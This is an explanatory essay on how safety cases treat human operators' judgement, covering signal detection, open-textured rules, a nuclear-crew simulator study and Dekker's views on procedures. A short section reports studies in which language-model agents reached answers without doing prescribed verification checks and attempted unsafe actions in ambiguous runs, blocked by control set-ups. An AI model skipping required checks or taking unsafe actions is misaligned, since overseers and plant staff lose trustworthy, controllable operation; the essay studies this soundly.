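# Modelling human operators' judgement and responsibility in assured human-machine systems

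## The operator's place in a system that must be shown to be safe

In a human-machine system, people and equipment do a job together. Examples include a chemical plant and its control-room staff, an airliner and its crew, and a self-driving test car and the person behind the wheel. If such a system could kill someone, the organisation that builds or runs it usually has to show, often to a regulator, that it is safe enough. Part of that demonstration tends to depend on an operator, a person whose decisions or actions during use affect whether the system stays safe. The operator may work the machine directly or supervise automation. Engineers have long-established ways to show that a valve or a relay will work as intended. Their ways of showing this for a person are weaker, and not only because people make mistakes.

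A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to harm if the surroundings are unfavourable enough. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), the manual for a hazard analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, gives the example of a chemical plant that releases toxic material. The release is a hazard even if the wind keeps the material away from people. A safety requirement is a condition that helps to keep the system safe, and the simplest way to write one is to state the opposite of a hazard. If the hazard is that aircraft fly too close together, the requirement is that they keep a minimum separation.

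A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For an airliner, the evidence might include component tests, software tests, maintenance inspections and pilots' training records. In *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident*, Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli (2023) take "acceptably safe" to mean that any remaining risk is tolerable and that design and operating measures have reduced it as far as is practicable.

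The system boundary separates what the analyst counts as the system from its environment. Leveson and Thomas stress that the analyst chooses this boundary, and they advise putting inside it the things over which designers have some control. At a nuclear plant, for example, engineers can control a release of radioactive material but not the direction of the wind, so the wind goes outside. The operator does not fit this advice neatly, because designers control the operator's screens, training and written instructions but not how the operator interprets them.

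### A relay and an operator

Suppose the pressure in a reaction vessel must never exceed 12 bar. A pressure relay, a switch that changes over at a set value, cuts off the feed at 11 bar. The relay is deterministic, which means it always gives the same output for the same input and internal state. An engineer can therefore specify everything it should do in one line, then test it on a bench by raising the pressure through 11 bar a few hundred times and checking whether the contacts open. Relays do stick or trip early, and their set points drift, but each of these faults is a deviation from a known specification, and records from similar relays give a fair idea of how often it happens.

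Now suppose the plant relies instead on a person in the control room, instructed to cut off the feed "if conditions degrade".

That person must first judge whether the condition holds, with no set point to test against. Suppose the pressure stands at 10.2 bar and has crept up for an hour, one thermometer has risen but its duplicate has not, and a pump sounds rough. Two competent operators could disagree about whether this counts as degrading, and one operator could judge it differently at the start and end of a night shift, without anyone having failed the way a stuck relay fails.

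If the answer is yes, the operator must still weigh what the instruction omits. Cutting the feed might starve a neighbouring unit, or fitters might be working beside the vent that a shutdown opens. A procedure (written instructions for what to do when stated conditions hold) cannot list every such circumstance. An operator who notices one has to decide how much it matters, whereas a relay trips regardless, which is sometimes its main advantage.

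The operator also has a role, which may give them authority to stop production without asking or require them to call the shift manager first. The role includes duties to monitor, log and hand over, which Ryan Conmy and colleagues call role responsibility, one of several senses of "responsibility". Unlike a relay, the operator can properly be asked afterwards to justify what they did.

Tightening a procedure's wording, for example by replacing "if conditions degrade" with "if the pressure passes 11 bar", removes much of the judgement but also much of the reason for having a person there, since a relay would do that job faster. Plants often leave a task with people because nobody has managed to write down its conditions completely, and even a well-written procedure leaves gaps. Alexander, Herbert and Kelly (2009), in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, describe a habit among analysts,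 including some safety engineers, of treating operators as procedure-following machines whose performance varies somewhat. This is convenient for analysis but, in their view, "quite wrong", because following a real procedure takes "significant leaps of interpretation and judgement".

The habit also distorts the numbers. *Three laws good* (Cook, Simpson and colleagues, 2018) repeats a complaint by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson that engineers either leave people out of hazard analysis or treat them as if they failed at random, like hardware. Human error is more systematic because it depends on context. An operator who misses an alarm because twenty others are sounding will probably miss it again in the same conditions, and so will the colleague on the next shift.

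### What the person is there to do

The person in the control-room example has one role, standing by to step in. Alexander and colleagues, writing about autonomous vehicles and other machines that work with little supervision, distinguish seven roles, each of which affects safety.

A person who stands by to intervene when something goes wrong serves as a safety function. Someone then has to argue that the person will intervene reliably, but Alexander and colleagues found that people often ignored or played down this step. Sometimes the person is present mainly because of legal or political requirements. Military forces and civil aviation both assume that one person is in charge at any moment and is by default responsible for what happens.

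A person may also do a part of the job that nobody has been able to automate. The person is then part of the mechanism and has to be analysed along with the rest of it. Cook and colleagues show how this role tends to grow. In their example, software steers a vessel or aircraft using several control surfaces. Verifying the software for every combination of failed surfaces takes far more work than verifying it with all of them working, because the combinations multiply. The easiest solution is to hand control to the operator whenever something has failed. The automation still handles the easy running, so the operator takes over only in the hard cases, out of practice and often with fewer colleagues than before.

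The relay comparison brings out most sharply the third role in the list, "necessary general intelligence", in which the person supplies the interpretation that procedures need. Some researchers in resilience engineering go further and hold that complex systems stay safe only through improvisation that no procedure could contain. Even if they are wrong, a safety case that lists foreseen tasks will not capture the operator's value if that value lies in handling what nobody foresaw.

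As a mediator, a person passes messages between the machine and other people and explains the machine's state. The remote pilot of an unmanned aircraft, for instance, can talk to an air traffic controller. People are also the machine's peers when they share roads or airspace with it, and they need to be able to predict what it will do. A car could safely use either side of an empty road, but British drivers keep left because other people rely on them to do so. Alexander and colleagues conclude that an autonomous machine can be "too clever and flexible to be safe".

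The two remaining roles, maintainer and rescuer, are easy to forget because they begin when the machine has stopped. Maintenance errors have caused unmanned aircraft to crash, and a British Army officer died in Afghanistan trying to recover one that had come down.

One person may hold several of these roles at once and move between them without notice. Alexander and colleagues write that people under pressure "will (not may)" step outside the roles others have defined for them. They therefore advise analysts to begin with the system without any operator who is there purely for safety, and to give people responsibilities only where the need is clear. This guards against claiming, for every hazard, that the operator will prevent it.

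### Drawing the boundary around machine and operator

An analyst has to decide whether human operators belong inside the system. Alexander and colleagues propose treating the machine, its control interface and one responsible operator as a single system, which they call a Combined Autonomous System, and analysing it in the scenarios that engineers expect it to meet. They rate this approach as no more than adequate.

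Treating the operator as part of the system limits the analysis to the scenario outside the system boundary and whatever the system definition includes inside it. Seen from outside, a remotely supervised aircraft with its supervisor looks the same as an aircraft with a pilot on board, so the top-level safety requirements can stay as they are, and how much of the flying the machine does is a design decision. This approach also suits laws and institutions built around having someone in charge. Official definitions allow it too. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), for example, allows a system to include personnel and procedures as well as equipment.

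*Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes an alarm function in the process industries as a chain: a sensor detects the problem, an alarm sounds, an operator responds, and a valve or other device acts. Under the definition in *Safety Related Alarm*, from EEMUA, a British association of engineering equipment users, anyone who claims that an alarm and its response cut a risk by more than a factor of ten must show that the whole function, operator included, fails on average in fewer than one in ten of the cases where the plant needs it. If the equipment fails once in 100 demands and the operator independently fails once in 10, the chain works with probability 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891 and fails with probability 0.109. The risk then falls by a factor of about 9.2, which is too little to support the claim. Even perfect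 equipment would raise the factor only to 10, still short of what the claim requires. The claim therefore depends on the human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails at a defined task when it is called for, and HSE leaves the choice of that figure outside its guidance.

The boundary makes the operator's contribution visible, which is better than assuming it, but it causes trouble after an accident. Alexander and colleagues warn that the arrangement leads towards "one operator, one site of blame". The boundary contains a machine that may have done exactly what its designers specified and a person who, with hindsight, could have acted otherwise. The people who wrote the vague instruction, cut the crew from three to one or decided which failures the software need not handle are outside it. An investigator who stays within the boundary will find the operator's error quickly,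 because the boundary contains few other possible causes. Cook and colleagues more bluntly call the operator a scapegoat for poor design.

In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver on board. Ryan Conmy and colleagues compared a bow-tie analysis with the findings of the accident investigation. A bow-tie analysis is a standard diagram that traces causes through a dangerous event to its consequences and marks the safeguards on either side. The diagram left out several roles and causes that mattered. Part of the difficulty is what political theorists call the problem of many hands. When developers, suppliers, managers and regulators all contribute to an outcome, it can be hard even in principle to say whose decision produced it, whereas the operator's action is easy to identify.

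Alexander and colleagues preferred a model of the whole organisation, in which both people and machines have responsibilities, capabilities and limits, and no single line separates "the operator" from everything else. In 2009 they could not point to a textbook that would guide a beginner through building one. The *STPA Handbook* has since partly filled that gap, but practice is uneven. *Human/machine interactions*, an entry in the assurance guidance from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, sets engineers the objective of finding where interactions between people and an autonomous system could make it deviate from required behaviour, but the centre has written "To be determined" under "practical guidance". For most projects the combined boundary remains the sensible place to start, provided that nobody treats it as showing who was responsible.

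### Which machines the comparison is with

The contrast with a relay applies to deterministic components, but not to every machine. In 2009 Alexander and colleagues wrote that interpreting a procedure was "not something that our current machines and computers can do", but computers can now do it. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a system in which an engineer writes an operating procedure in ordinary language and a large language model, an AI system trained on text, uses it to issue commands to industrial equipment. When the procedure did not cover a situation, the models usually used something like common sense, though not always accurately.

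Even with that ability, a language model is less predictable than a relay. Developers usually build some randomness into its output, as CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) points out, so the same input can produce different responses. Hardware adds further variation. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared the probabilities that models assigned to candidate next words on different processors and with different numbers of requests handled together. The variation was negligible where a probability was close to 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, where the models' predictions were least certain.

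An engineer could remove most of this variation by fixing the software, the hardware and the settings. The same text would then always give the same answer, and the model would technically meet the definition of determinism. But determinism is useful in a safety case because somebody can write down in advance the right output for every input that matters. Nobody can do that for an instruction like "if conditions degrade", whether a person or a program reads it.

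In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) ran four AI models through written business procedures in 12 main subject areas. The smallest model averaged 20 different sequences of actions per area. Some of that variety was legitimate, since different cases call for different branches. But when verifying business customers, each model reached between 31 and 49 per cent of its correct answers without doing any of the prescribed checks. All four models followed the procedure more often when given it one step at a time, but accuracy fell in some branching procedures, where a model needed to look ahead. Schabert and Peters note that strict checklists similarly make human workers more consistent but less able to catch a mistake in the checklist.

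CISA and its eight partner agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial control, because they may be unreliable and can produce plausible falsehoods. Ambiguous conditions are a good place to test for this weakness. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) tested a fairly small model, with its reasoning mode switched off, under two control set-ups. The model attempted nothing unsafe in 24 normal runs under either set-up. In 24 ambiguous runs, it made 37 unsafe attempts under the stricter set-up, which blocked them all, and 13 under the other. Under the stricter set-up, the model completed 13 of the ambiguous runs and a human took over in the other 11. Stronger models may well do better, and the experimenters' own rules decided what counted as unsafe.

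## Judging whether the conditions in a rule are met

An operator who is unsure whether the condition "if conditions degrade" is met may lack facts about the plant or a definition of "degrade". If a pump sounds rough, better instruments can reduce doubt about whether its shaft is cracked, and a fitter could find out by taking it apart. But even knowing the exact state of every pump and gauge would not settle whether an hour of slowly rising pressure counts as degrading, because somebody has to decide what the word covers.

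Most real cases involve both some vagueness in the instruction and some uncertainty about the state of the machine, and fixing one does not fix the other. Redrafting can clarify the instruction, but an operator who cannot hear the pump would still need another source of information, such as a vibration sensor.

### Uncertain evidence about a clear condition

Suppose the instruction is to cut off the feed if the pump's shaft has cracked. The condition is clear, but the operator can judge it only from sound and vibration, and healthy pumps are noisy on some days. Signal detection theory is a mathematical model of how people make yes-or-no decisions from unreliable evidence. In its simplest form, the evidence is a single number, here the strength of the vibration as the operator perceives it. This number varies from day to day whether or not the shaft has cracked, so the model describes it with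 two overlapping bell curves, one for healthy shafts and one for cracked ones.

*Beyond detection rate*, an article about how people's performance declines during long periods of monitoring, sets out the four possible outcomes. If the shaft has cracked, cutting off the feed is a hit and carrying on is a miss. If the shaft is healthy, cutting off the feed is a false alarm and carrying on is a correct rejection.

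Sensitivity and the response criterion determine how often each outcome occurs. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their standard deviation. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the operator is guessing. The response criterion is how much evidence the operator requires before treating a condition as met. Lowering it produces more hits and more false alarms.

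A hit rate alone is therefore weak evidence of skill. An operator who catches 95 per cent of cracked shafts may be good at hearing cracks, or may raise the alarm often, including for intact shafts. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains how researchers separate the two. They convert the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F into standard normal scores and subtract the second from the first: d′ = z(H) − z(F).

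### Where the operator should set the criterion

The best criterion depends on how likely the event is and how bad each kind of mistake is. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* illustrates the second factor with a commuter who looks out of the window before deciding whether to cycle or drive. Driving on a dry day is a false alarm and cycling in the rain is a miss, and most people mind one more than the other.

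For the operator, let p be the prior, the probability that the event is happening before anyone looks at the evidence. Let L be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is happening than if it is not. The expected cost of doing nothing is then proportional to p × L × (cost of a miss), and the expected cost of acting is proportional to (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). If correct decisions cost nothing, the operator should act whenever doing nothing has the higher expected cost, which means whenever

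L > (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss).

The optimal threshold is thus the odds against the event multiplied by the ratio of the error costs.

If an event has a prior of 1 per cent and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, multiplying the odds against the event (99 to 1) by 1/100 gives a threshold of 0.99. The event's rarity and its seriousness almost cancel out, so the operator should act as soon as the evidence fits the event about as well as it fits normal running. For an operator with d′ = 2 and two curves of equal spread, that point lies almost exactly midway between the curves' centres. About 84 per cent of the curve for real events and about 16 per cent of the curve for normal running lie above it.

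The table shows what follows over 10,000 such decisions, of which 100 involve a real event. An alarm here means that the operator acts.

| Case | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs as above, d′ = 2 | 84 | 16 | 1,583 | about 1 in 20 |
| Needless action ten times as costly to the operator, d′ = 2 | 44 | 56 | 158 | about 1 in 5 |
| Costs as above, d′ = 3 | 93 | 7 | 666 | about 1 in 8 |

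In the first case, the operator follows the best possible policy and is still wrong about 19 of every 20 times they act. A manager who sees only the shutdown records might well conclude that the operator is too quick to act.

If the manager responds by punishing needless shutdowns ten times as heavily, the operator's threshold rises to 9.9 and the hit rate falls to about 44 per cent, although the operator's sensitivity has not changed. The records look better because a larger share of the shutdowns are justified, but the operator now misses 56 real events instead of 16. Counting a false alarm as one unit and a miss as 100, the plant's total loss rises from about 3,160 units to 5,740.

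Making the event ten times rarer has almost the same effect on the threshold as the punishment. With a prior of 0.1 per cent, the odds against the event are 999 to 1 and the threshold becomes 9.99. An observer therefore cannot tell from a string of misses whether the operator fears a reprimand or has correctly learned that real events hardly ever happen. Only the third case in the table, in which a better sensor raises d′ to 3, has both more hits and fewer false alarms than the first.

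The model assumes one decision on fixed evidence, whereas an operator in a control room can often wait five minutes, ask a colleague or send someone to look at the pump. The prior and the costs are usually rough guesses, and serious events are too rare to measure d′ from plant records. The formula is therefore more useful for predicting which way a change will shift an operator's judgement than for predicting the hit rate.

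### Checking the outputs of AI systems

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who check what an AI system produces. The signal is an error in the output, such as a wrong classification or an unfair result. Sensitivity is how well the person detects errors. Response bias is the person's tendency to report an error given a certain amount of perceived evidence, and it results from how strict or lenient their response criterion is. Langer and colleagues give examples of how the task, the system and the person may each affect sensitivity and response bias. They provide a framework, and a later section covers measurements of how well people do this work.

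*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a more recent framework for human oversight, also treats monitoring as signal detection. One of its preconditions for success is that the person can notice the relevant cues. A badly designed interface, too little viewing time or poor training can prevent this. An employer who only tells reviewers to flag more outputs fixes none of these problems. The reviewers will lower their criterion, which will produce more false alarms as well as more hits.

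Inaccuracy fits the theory easily, because a scan that an AI system classed as healthy either shows a tumour or does not. Unfairness is harder to fit because, as Langer and colleagues point out, somebody must first choose a standard of fairness. If a recruitment program shortlists 30 per cent of male applicants and 20 per cent of female applicants, a reviewer who thinks fairness requires equal shortlisting rates will flag the result. But a reviewer who thinks it requires equal treatment of equally qualified applicants will first want to see the qualifications. Until someone settles which standard applies, nobody can say which flags are hits and which are false alarms, so d′ has no definite value.

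People's own standards may also shift with the stakes. *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026) reports experiments on how observers judge possible gender discrimination. The extent of the harm had a small effect on observers' sensitivity and a large effect on their response bias. The paper connects the change in bias to the standard observers used for a fair decision. A person who seems to demand less evidence may instead be applying a different idea of what "discrimination" covers.

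### Words that leave cases open

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart examined this problem in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. A motor car is plainly a vehicle, but bicycles, aeroplanes and roller skates have only some of a car's features, and the rule's wording does not settle whether it covers them. Hart's term "open texture" means that general words have clear cases but at some point become uncertain in their application. The person applying the rule must then decide whether the new case resembles the clear ones closely enough in relevant ways. Hart wrote that this decision need not be arbitrary but is "in effect a choice".

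Guidance on interpretation helps only up to a point, since it also consists of general words. Hart gave two deeper reasons why rule-makers cannot settle every case in advance. They do not know every combination of circumstances that will arise, and partly for that reason they have not fully decided what they want. Someone who bans vehicles to keep a park quiet may never have thought about electric toy cars, and so may not have decided how much quiet to give up for the children who enjoy them. Likewise, whoever wrote "if conditions degrade" may never have decided whether an operator should starve a neighbouring unit to stop a slow pressure rise, in which case the operator cannot settle the question by working out what the writer intended.

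One response is to fix the meaning with a number. Hart warned that rigid definitions settle future cases "in advance, but also in the dark", though he thought specific rules work well where one consideration nearly always outweighs the rest. Pressure close to a vessel's bursting point is probably such a consideration, which is why a relay set at 11 bar is uncontroversial. Where circumstances vary more, a legislature may set a general requirement, such as a safe system of work, and leave an expert body to specify what it means in each industry. Similarly, a plant's engineers can turn a general criterion into figures for each unit.

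The law also uses standards such as reasonable care, which people must apply for themselves. They may learn only afterwards, from a court, that they fell short. An operator given a vague instruction is in much the same position, except that an accident inquiry makes the judgement instead of a court.

Even clear words may not settle a case. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, recounts the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's example of a military truck in perfect working order that stands in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller argued that nobody could tell whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for. He was objecting to the idea that language alone settles the clear cases. The same difficulty arises when engineers deliberately take a pressure vessel past 11 bar during a test with water. The reading satisfies the words of the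 instruction, but there is no reaction to stop.

### How reactor crews handled gaps in their procedures

Nuclear plants are a hard test case for these problems because crews follow detailed, step-by-step emergency procedures that specify which readings to check, how to interpret them and which controls to operate. In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) investigated whether crews with such procedures still needed situation assessment (explaining what the system is doing and why) and response planning (deciding what to do about it).

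Roth and colleagues used training simulators at two plants. Up to 11 crews from each plant took part in two simulated emergencies, and the final analysis covered 38 runs. Some crews were currently on shift, and others were office staff keeping their licences current. A full crew had five members: one who read out the procedures and directed the work, two at the controls, a shift supervisor and a technical advisor. The researchers used videotapes to identify every action that no procedure step had called for, such as checking a gauge to test a hunch or fetching a piping diagram. They treated these actions as evidence that the crew was working out the situation for itself.

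One emergency began with reactor coolant leaking into a connected low-pressure system. Some of the coolant escaped into a tank inside the containment building. The tank burst and radiation in the building rose, much as it would after an ordinary coolant leak there, so the procedures led crews to the instructions for an ordinary leak. At the first plant, those instructions included a step to "try and identify and isolate the leakage", with no advice on how. The second plant had a procedure for this exact type of leak, but several crews could not reach it because the symptoms had not yet appeared when they came to the step that would have sent them there. Most crews at both plants still found the leak using diagrams and alarm printouts.

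They had to do this while moving quickly through the procedures towards cooling the reactor down. Six crews split into two groups, one to look for the leak and one to continue the steps, and reached the cooldown procedure after 33 minutes on average. Ten crews alternated between the two tasks and took 52 minutes. The difference was statistically significant, but nobody assigned the crews to a method, so the more capable crews may have been more likely to split up.

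In the other emergency, the steam generators lost all their feedwater, the water that carries heat away from the reactor. While trying to restore it, crews had to open and then close a relief valve on the pressuriser, the tank that controls the pressure of the reactor coolant. The researchers had arranged for the valve to keep leaking while its indicator showed it as closed, and the procedures did not help with this second fault.

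Detecting the leak was almost a textbook signal detection task. A leak lowers the pressure and water level in the pressuriser, but so did the cooling that the crews had started. The crews also kept starting pumps and switching heaters, which changed what a normal reading would be. At the second plant, level and pressure fell a long way even in runs where the crew had already stopped the leak.

Five of the eight crews that the researchers analysed at the first plant worked out that steam was escaping from the pressuriser. One of these crews noticed that the level was rising while the pressure fell, realised what this meant and closed a second valve in the line in time to stop the tank that collected the steam from bursting. Another crew saw the same symptoms but treated them as separate faults, and after the tank had burst, the operator directing that crew said, "There's something we can't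 account for over here."

### "If conditions degrade" in practice

Early in the feedwater emergency, the procedure required crews to block automatic safety injection (SI), the system that pumps water into the reactor's coolant circuit when it detects a problem. A caution beside this step, "manual SI actuation may be required if conditions degrade", was the only written guidance on when to start the system by hand. Injection would make up for the coolant lost through the leaking valve, but it could delay the return of feedwater or force the crew to cool the reactor in a less desirable way. The caution therefore gave crews discretion, the authority to choose among actions when the instructions do not specify which one to take.

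All eight crews at the first plant saw signs that conditions in the reactor were getting worse, including a steam bubble in the reactor vessel. Six of them discussed injection, or the cooling method that includes it, during the emergency. Only one decided to inject, and it held off because its technical advisor advised it to. Four of the others decided against injecting because they could not find procedural guidance telling them to.

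The guidance was in the caution, which four of the eight crews had read aloud. None mentioned it when debating whether to inject, and when the instructor brought it up afterwards, they did not think it had applied. Six crews said they could do nothing about the worsening conditions until they met an explicit criterion in the procedures, such as a reactor vessel water level reading below 40 per cent. The runs ended before the level fell that far, so it is impossible to know whether they would have waited.

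These crews were doing what Hart called formalism. They replaced a general word with a few fixed features and treated any situation without those features as outside the rule. At the second plant, some crews regarded a pressuriser level below 17 per cent as degraded enough to consider injection. Nine of the ten crews there read the caution aloud, and two brought it up again when they became worried. Roth and colleagues concluded that the caution might need clarifying. The plants differed in their procedures, training and version of the emergency, so the contrast cannot be attributed to any one of these.

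The study did not test why crews preferred explicit criteria. Fear of blame is one possibility, and the worked example shows how strongly it could affect a criterion. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker describes a double bind in which operators risk criticism both for following a rule and for adapting it. One exchange at the second plant may show something similar. A written criterion called for injection, and the technical advisor thought it would do no good. The operator directing the crew agreed but added, "by the letter of the law I don't want to get in trouble here". This was a single remark, and the crew still went on to use its judgement.

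In the caution, "degrade" was open-textured, and "may be required" did not make clear that the crew could decide for itself. A number would have made "degrade" precise, but it would also have prejudged cases that nobody had thought about. A plain statement that the crew could inject on its own judgement, with a note of what to weigh, would have clarified the permission without defining "degrade". That might have helped crews more, since most did not realise that they had a choice.

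### When the words applied but the purpose might not

At the second plant, the crews eventually restored feedwater by an unusual route and then, as the rules required, returned to the procedure they had been following when they lost feedwater. Some of its steps no longer made sense. One was to close the valves the feedwater was now flowing through, and all eight crews that reached this step left the valves open. The background document for the procedures covered such situations and said that operators would need to use judgement.

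A later, harder step told crews to start safety injection if pressure in the pressuriser was below 1,830 pounds per square inch. Pressure was below that figure for all seven crews that reached the step, and all seven decided not to inject. As with Fuller's truck, the rule's wording clearly covered the case. The crews reasoned that their own cooling had caused the low pressure, that they had no leak to make up for, and that injection might make them lose the feedwater they had just recovered.

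Five crews were right, but the other two still had the leaking valve and reached the wrong conclusion by much the same reasoning. One later injected when a different criterion was met. The other had not recognised the problem when the run ended. Most of its members knew about the exercise beforehand and were feeding information to the one who did not. Strict compliance could also lead to the wrong action. Another crew, which had no leak, had injected at once because the pressuriser level had met a written criterion.

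In signal detection terms, the seven crews had no hits in two chances and no false alarms in five. Always answering no indicates a high criterion but gives no measure of sensitivity, so these decisions cannot show whether the crews could tell a leak from a cooldown. What the crews did before deciding is more informative. In one crew without a leak, the technical advisor checked the pump seals, the containment pressure and the radiation monitors before the others settled on leaving injection off. Checks like these can increase sensitivity (d′) without additional sensors.

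Crews also used judgement to catch simple mistakes. In three runs, the crew missed an instruction to switch to another procedure and carried on with the wrong one. Each crew noticed within two steps, when they reached an action that made no sense given their understanding of the plant.

### Other plants and other procedures

Most crews dealt with their emergencies well. Roth and colleagues estimate that about one crew in ten had difficulty finding the source of the problem, although for the leaking valve at the first plant it was three in eight. The researchers designed the scenarios to be difficult, so neither figure is a failure rate for real emergencies. The analysis relied on what operators said and did, and missed anything they noticed silently. Because every crew at a plant worked from the same text, the study cannot show that different wording, or a milder attitude to needless injection,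 would have changed anyone's decision.

The results also allow different views of what procedures are for. Someone who thinks procedures should cover every contingency will see the gaps as faults to correct. A defender of strict compliance can reply that following the steps mechanically would eventually have prevented serious core damage in these scenarios, though only after conditions had become considerably worse. Roth and colleagues prefer a third view, that unforeseen situations will keep arising and operators need the skill to handle them. They concede that their experiment does not prove this and rely on the record of real accidents. Their cases partly support this view. A writer could easily add detail to the step about finding the leak, but the order in which symptoms happened to appear kept crews from reaching another procedure, and anticipating every such order would be very difficult.

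Roth and colleagues noticed that crews looked ahead, went back and consulted several procedures at once, and recommended that computerised procedures make this easy. Software that follows the transitions itself should prevent slips like the three missed switches. But software that checked the pressure step literally would have recommended injection to all seven crews, five of which had no leak. Crews may also find it harder to overrule a screen than a page, which simulator trials could test by presenting the same steps in both forms. For a condition like "degrade", the designer has to set a numerical threshold or leave the judgement to the crew.

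Severe accidents, in which the reactor core overheats beyond what the plant's designers allowed for, make both kinds of doubt worse. In *Cognitive Skill Training for Nuclear Power Plant Operational Decision Making*, Mumaw, Swatzler and colleagues (1994) expected that reliable readings would be harder to obtain then and that the written guidance might be less prescriptive than ordinary emergency procedures. They also expected that decision-making authority might move away from the control room, in which case the people interpreting the guidance would depend on others for the gauge readings.

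## Weighing what the instructions leave out

In Roth and colleagues' study, seven reactor crews left safety injection off when a written step called for it. They understood the step and could read the gauge, but they thought the step was wrong for their plant at that moment.

When an operator has a reason to act against the instructions that the instructions do not mention, the operator has to decide whether that reason may override them. If the operator then deliberately breaks a rule to serve its purpose or a more important one, that is a departure. Skipping a step to finish early is a deviation from the procedure but not a departure in this sense.

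### Why a sound rule gives some wrong answers

Frederick Schauer explained the general problem in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A rule rests on a generalisation, such as the belief that dogs disturb diners. If a restaurant bans dogs for this reason, the ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out a placid guide dog that would not disturb diners, and under-inclusive because it admits a shouting customer who does disturb them.

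An instruction to cut the feed at 11 bar stops a harmless pressure test with water, but permits 9 bar in a vessel with a corroded weld. Lowering the limit to 8 bar would protect the corroded vessel but stop more harmless runs. A writer can add exceptions, but each exception is another generalisation that also stops some harmless runs and permits some dangerous ones.

Following such a rule every time can still produce fewer mistakes than judging each case. Suppose a rule comes up 1,000 times and gives the wrong answer in 20. Operators who always follow it make 20 mistakes. Operators who judge for themselves might recognise 16 of the 20 exceptions, but also wrongly see an exception in 49 (5 per cent) of the other 980 cases. Together with the 4 exceptions they miss, that makes 53 mistakes.

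The result depends on the costs. Let q be the share of cases in which the rule is wrong, h the share of those that operators recognise, and f the share of ordinary cases that they mistake for exceptions. Judging each case is better when

q × h × (cost of wrongly following) > (1 − q) × f × (cost of wrongly departing).

With the figures above, using judgement is better than always following the rule only if wrongly following the rule does more than about three times as much harm as wrongly departing from it. In an emergency it might do a thousand times as much. On an ordinary shift the two errors may be about equally harmful, and operators would then have to cut their false exceptions from 5 per cent to about 1.6 per cent for judgement to do as well as the rule.

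Schauer saw that an organisation may be right to demand compliance, because it cannot tell in advance which operators will judge well, even when an operator who has correctly recognised an exception may also be right to depart from the instructions. Better-drafted instructions make such conflicts rarer but do not eliminate them.

In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz described "exclusionary" reasons, which are reasons not to act on other reasons. In one of his examples, a friend offers Ann an investment late in the evening and she must decide by midnight. She is too tired to trust her judgement, so she declines without forming a view on whether the investment is good. An operator near the end of a night shift might similarly follow a procedure without forming a view on its merits.

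Excluding a reason differs from outweighing it. If a shutdown rule merely outweighs lost production, a large enough loss will override the rule. If the rule excludes lost production, it makes no difference whether the shutdown costs £50,000 or £5 million. The operator may still consider and report the loss, but may not act on it. Schauer treated rules more as strong presumptions, which an exceptional reason could overcome.

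Raz's exclusions also have limits. A rule that excludes production losses need not exclude the safety of fitters working beside the vent. Procedures seldom make these limits clear, so an operator who notices the fitters has to guess whether the procedure's writer meant to exclude their safety or never thought of it.

### Two models of what a procedure is for

Dekker (2003) argues in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* that organisations tend to hold one of two models of procedures, usually without stating it. In the first, a procedure is the best-thought-out and therefore safest way to do a job. People follow it mostly by matching the situation to an if-then rule, and safety results from people following procedures. Managers who think this way respond to an accident with more rules or stricter enforcement. For example, after US fighters shot down two US Black Hawk helicopters over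 northern Iraq, a headquarters in Europe sent out new rules in documents several inches thick.

In the second model, a procedure is a resource people use while working out what to do. It cannot cover every circumstance or determine when it applies, so safety depends on people's skill in judging when and how to adapt it. Dekker's example is the checklist airline pilots complete before landing. Most items, such as lowering the landing gear, are mechanical, and engineers could have automated them. But in 2003 no airliner had a fully automated checklist, because landings differ in timing, workload and priorities.

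The first model works well where exceptions are rare or hard to recognise, and the second where they are common and a trained person can spot them. Most plants have tasks of both kinds.

Dekker's double bind affects operators under either model. Harm may follow whether they keep to a procedure that needed adapting or adapt one without knowing enough. Others will then blame them for inflexibility in the first case and for breaking the rules in the second. Pressure to comply leaves the bind in place and raises the operators' response criterion, so they need more evidence before adapting a procedure, and collecting it takes time. Giving them more leeway without more skill lowers the criterion and produces more failed adaptations.

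Dekker therefore wants organisations to find out why practice differs from procedure, and to train people to adapt. One aviation proposal was to decide in advance which tasks overloaded pilots should drop first. He conceded that nobody yet knew much about how to teach the broader skill of adapting, which is a serious weakness because his remedy depends on teaching it.

### Swissair 111: keeping to the checklist

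Dekker illustrates the dilemma with Swissair Flight 111, which crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998. The pilots noticed a burning smell and then smoke in the cockpit. The co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and dump fuel early so that the aircraft would be light enough to land. The captain told him not to descend too fast, insisted on working through the smoke and fire checklists, and put off deciding about the fuel. The fire spread, the aircraft became uncontrollable, and all 229 people on board died.

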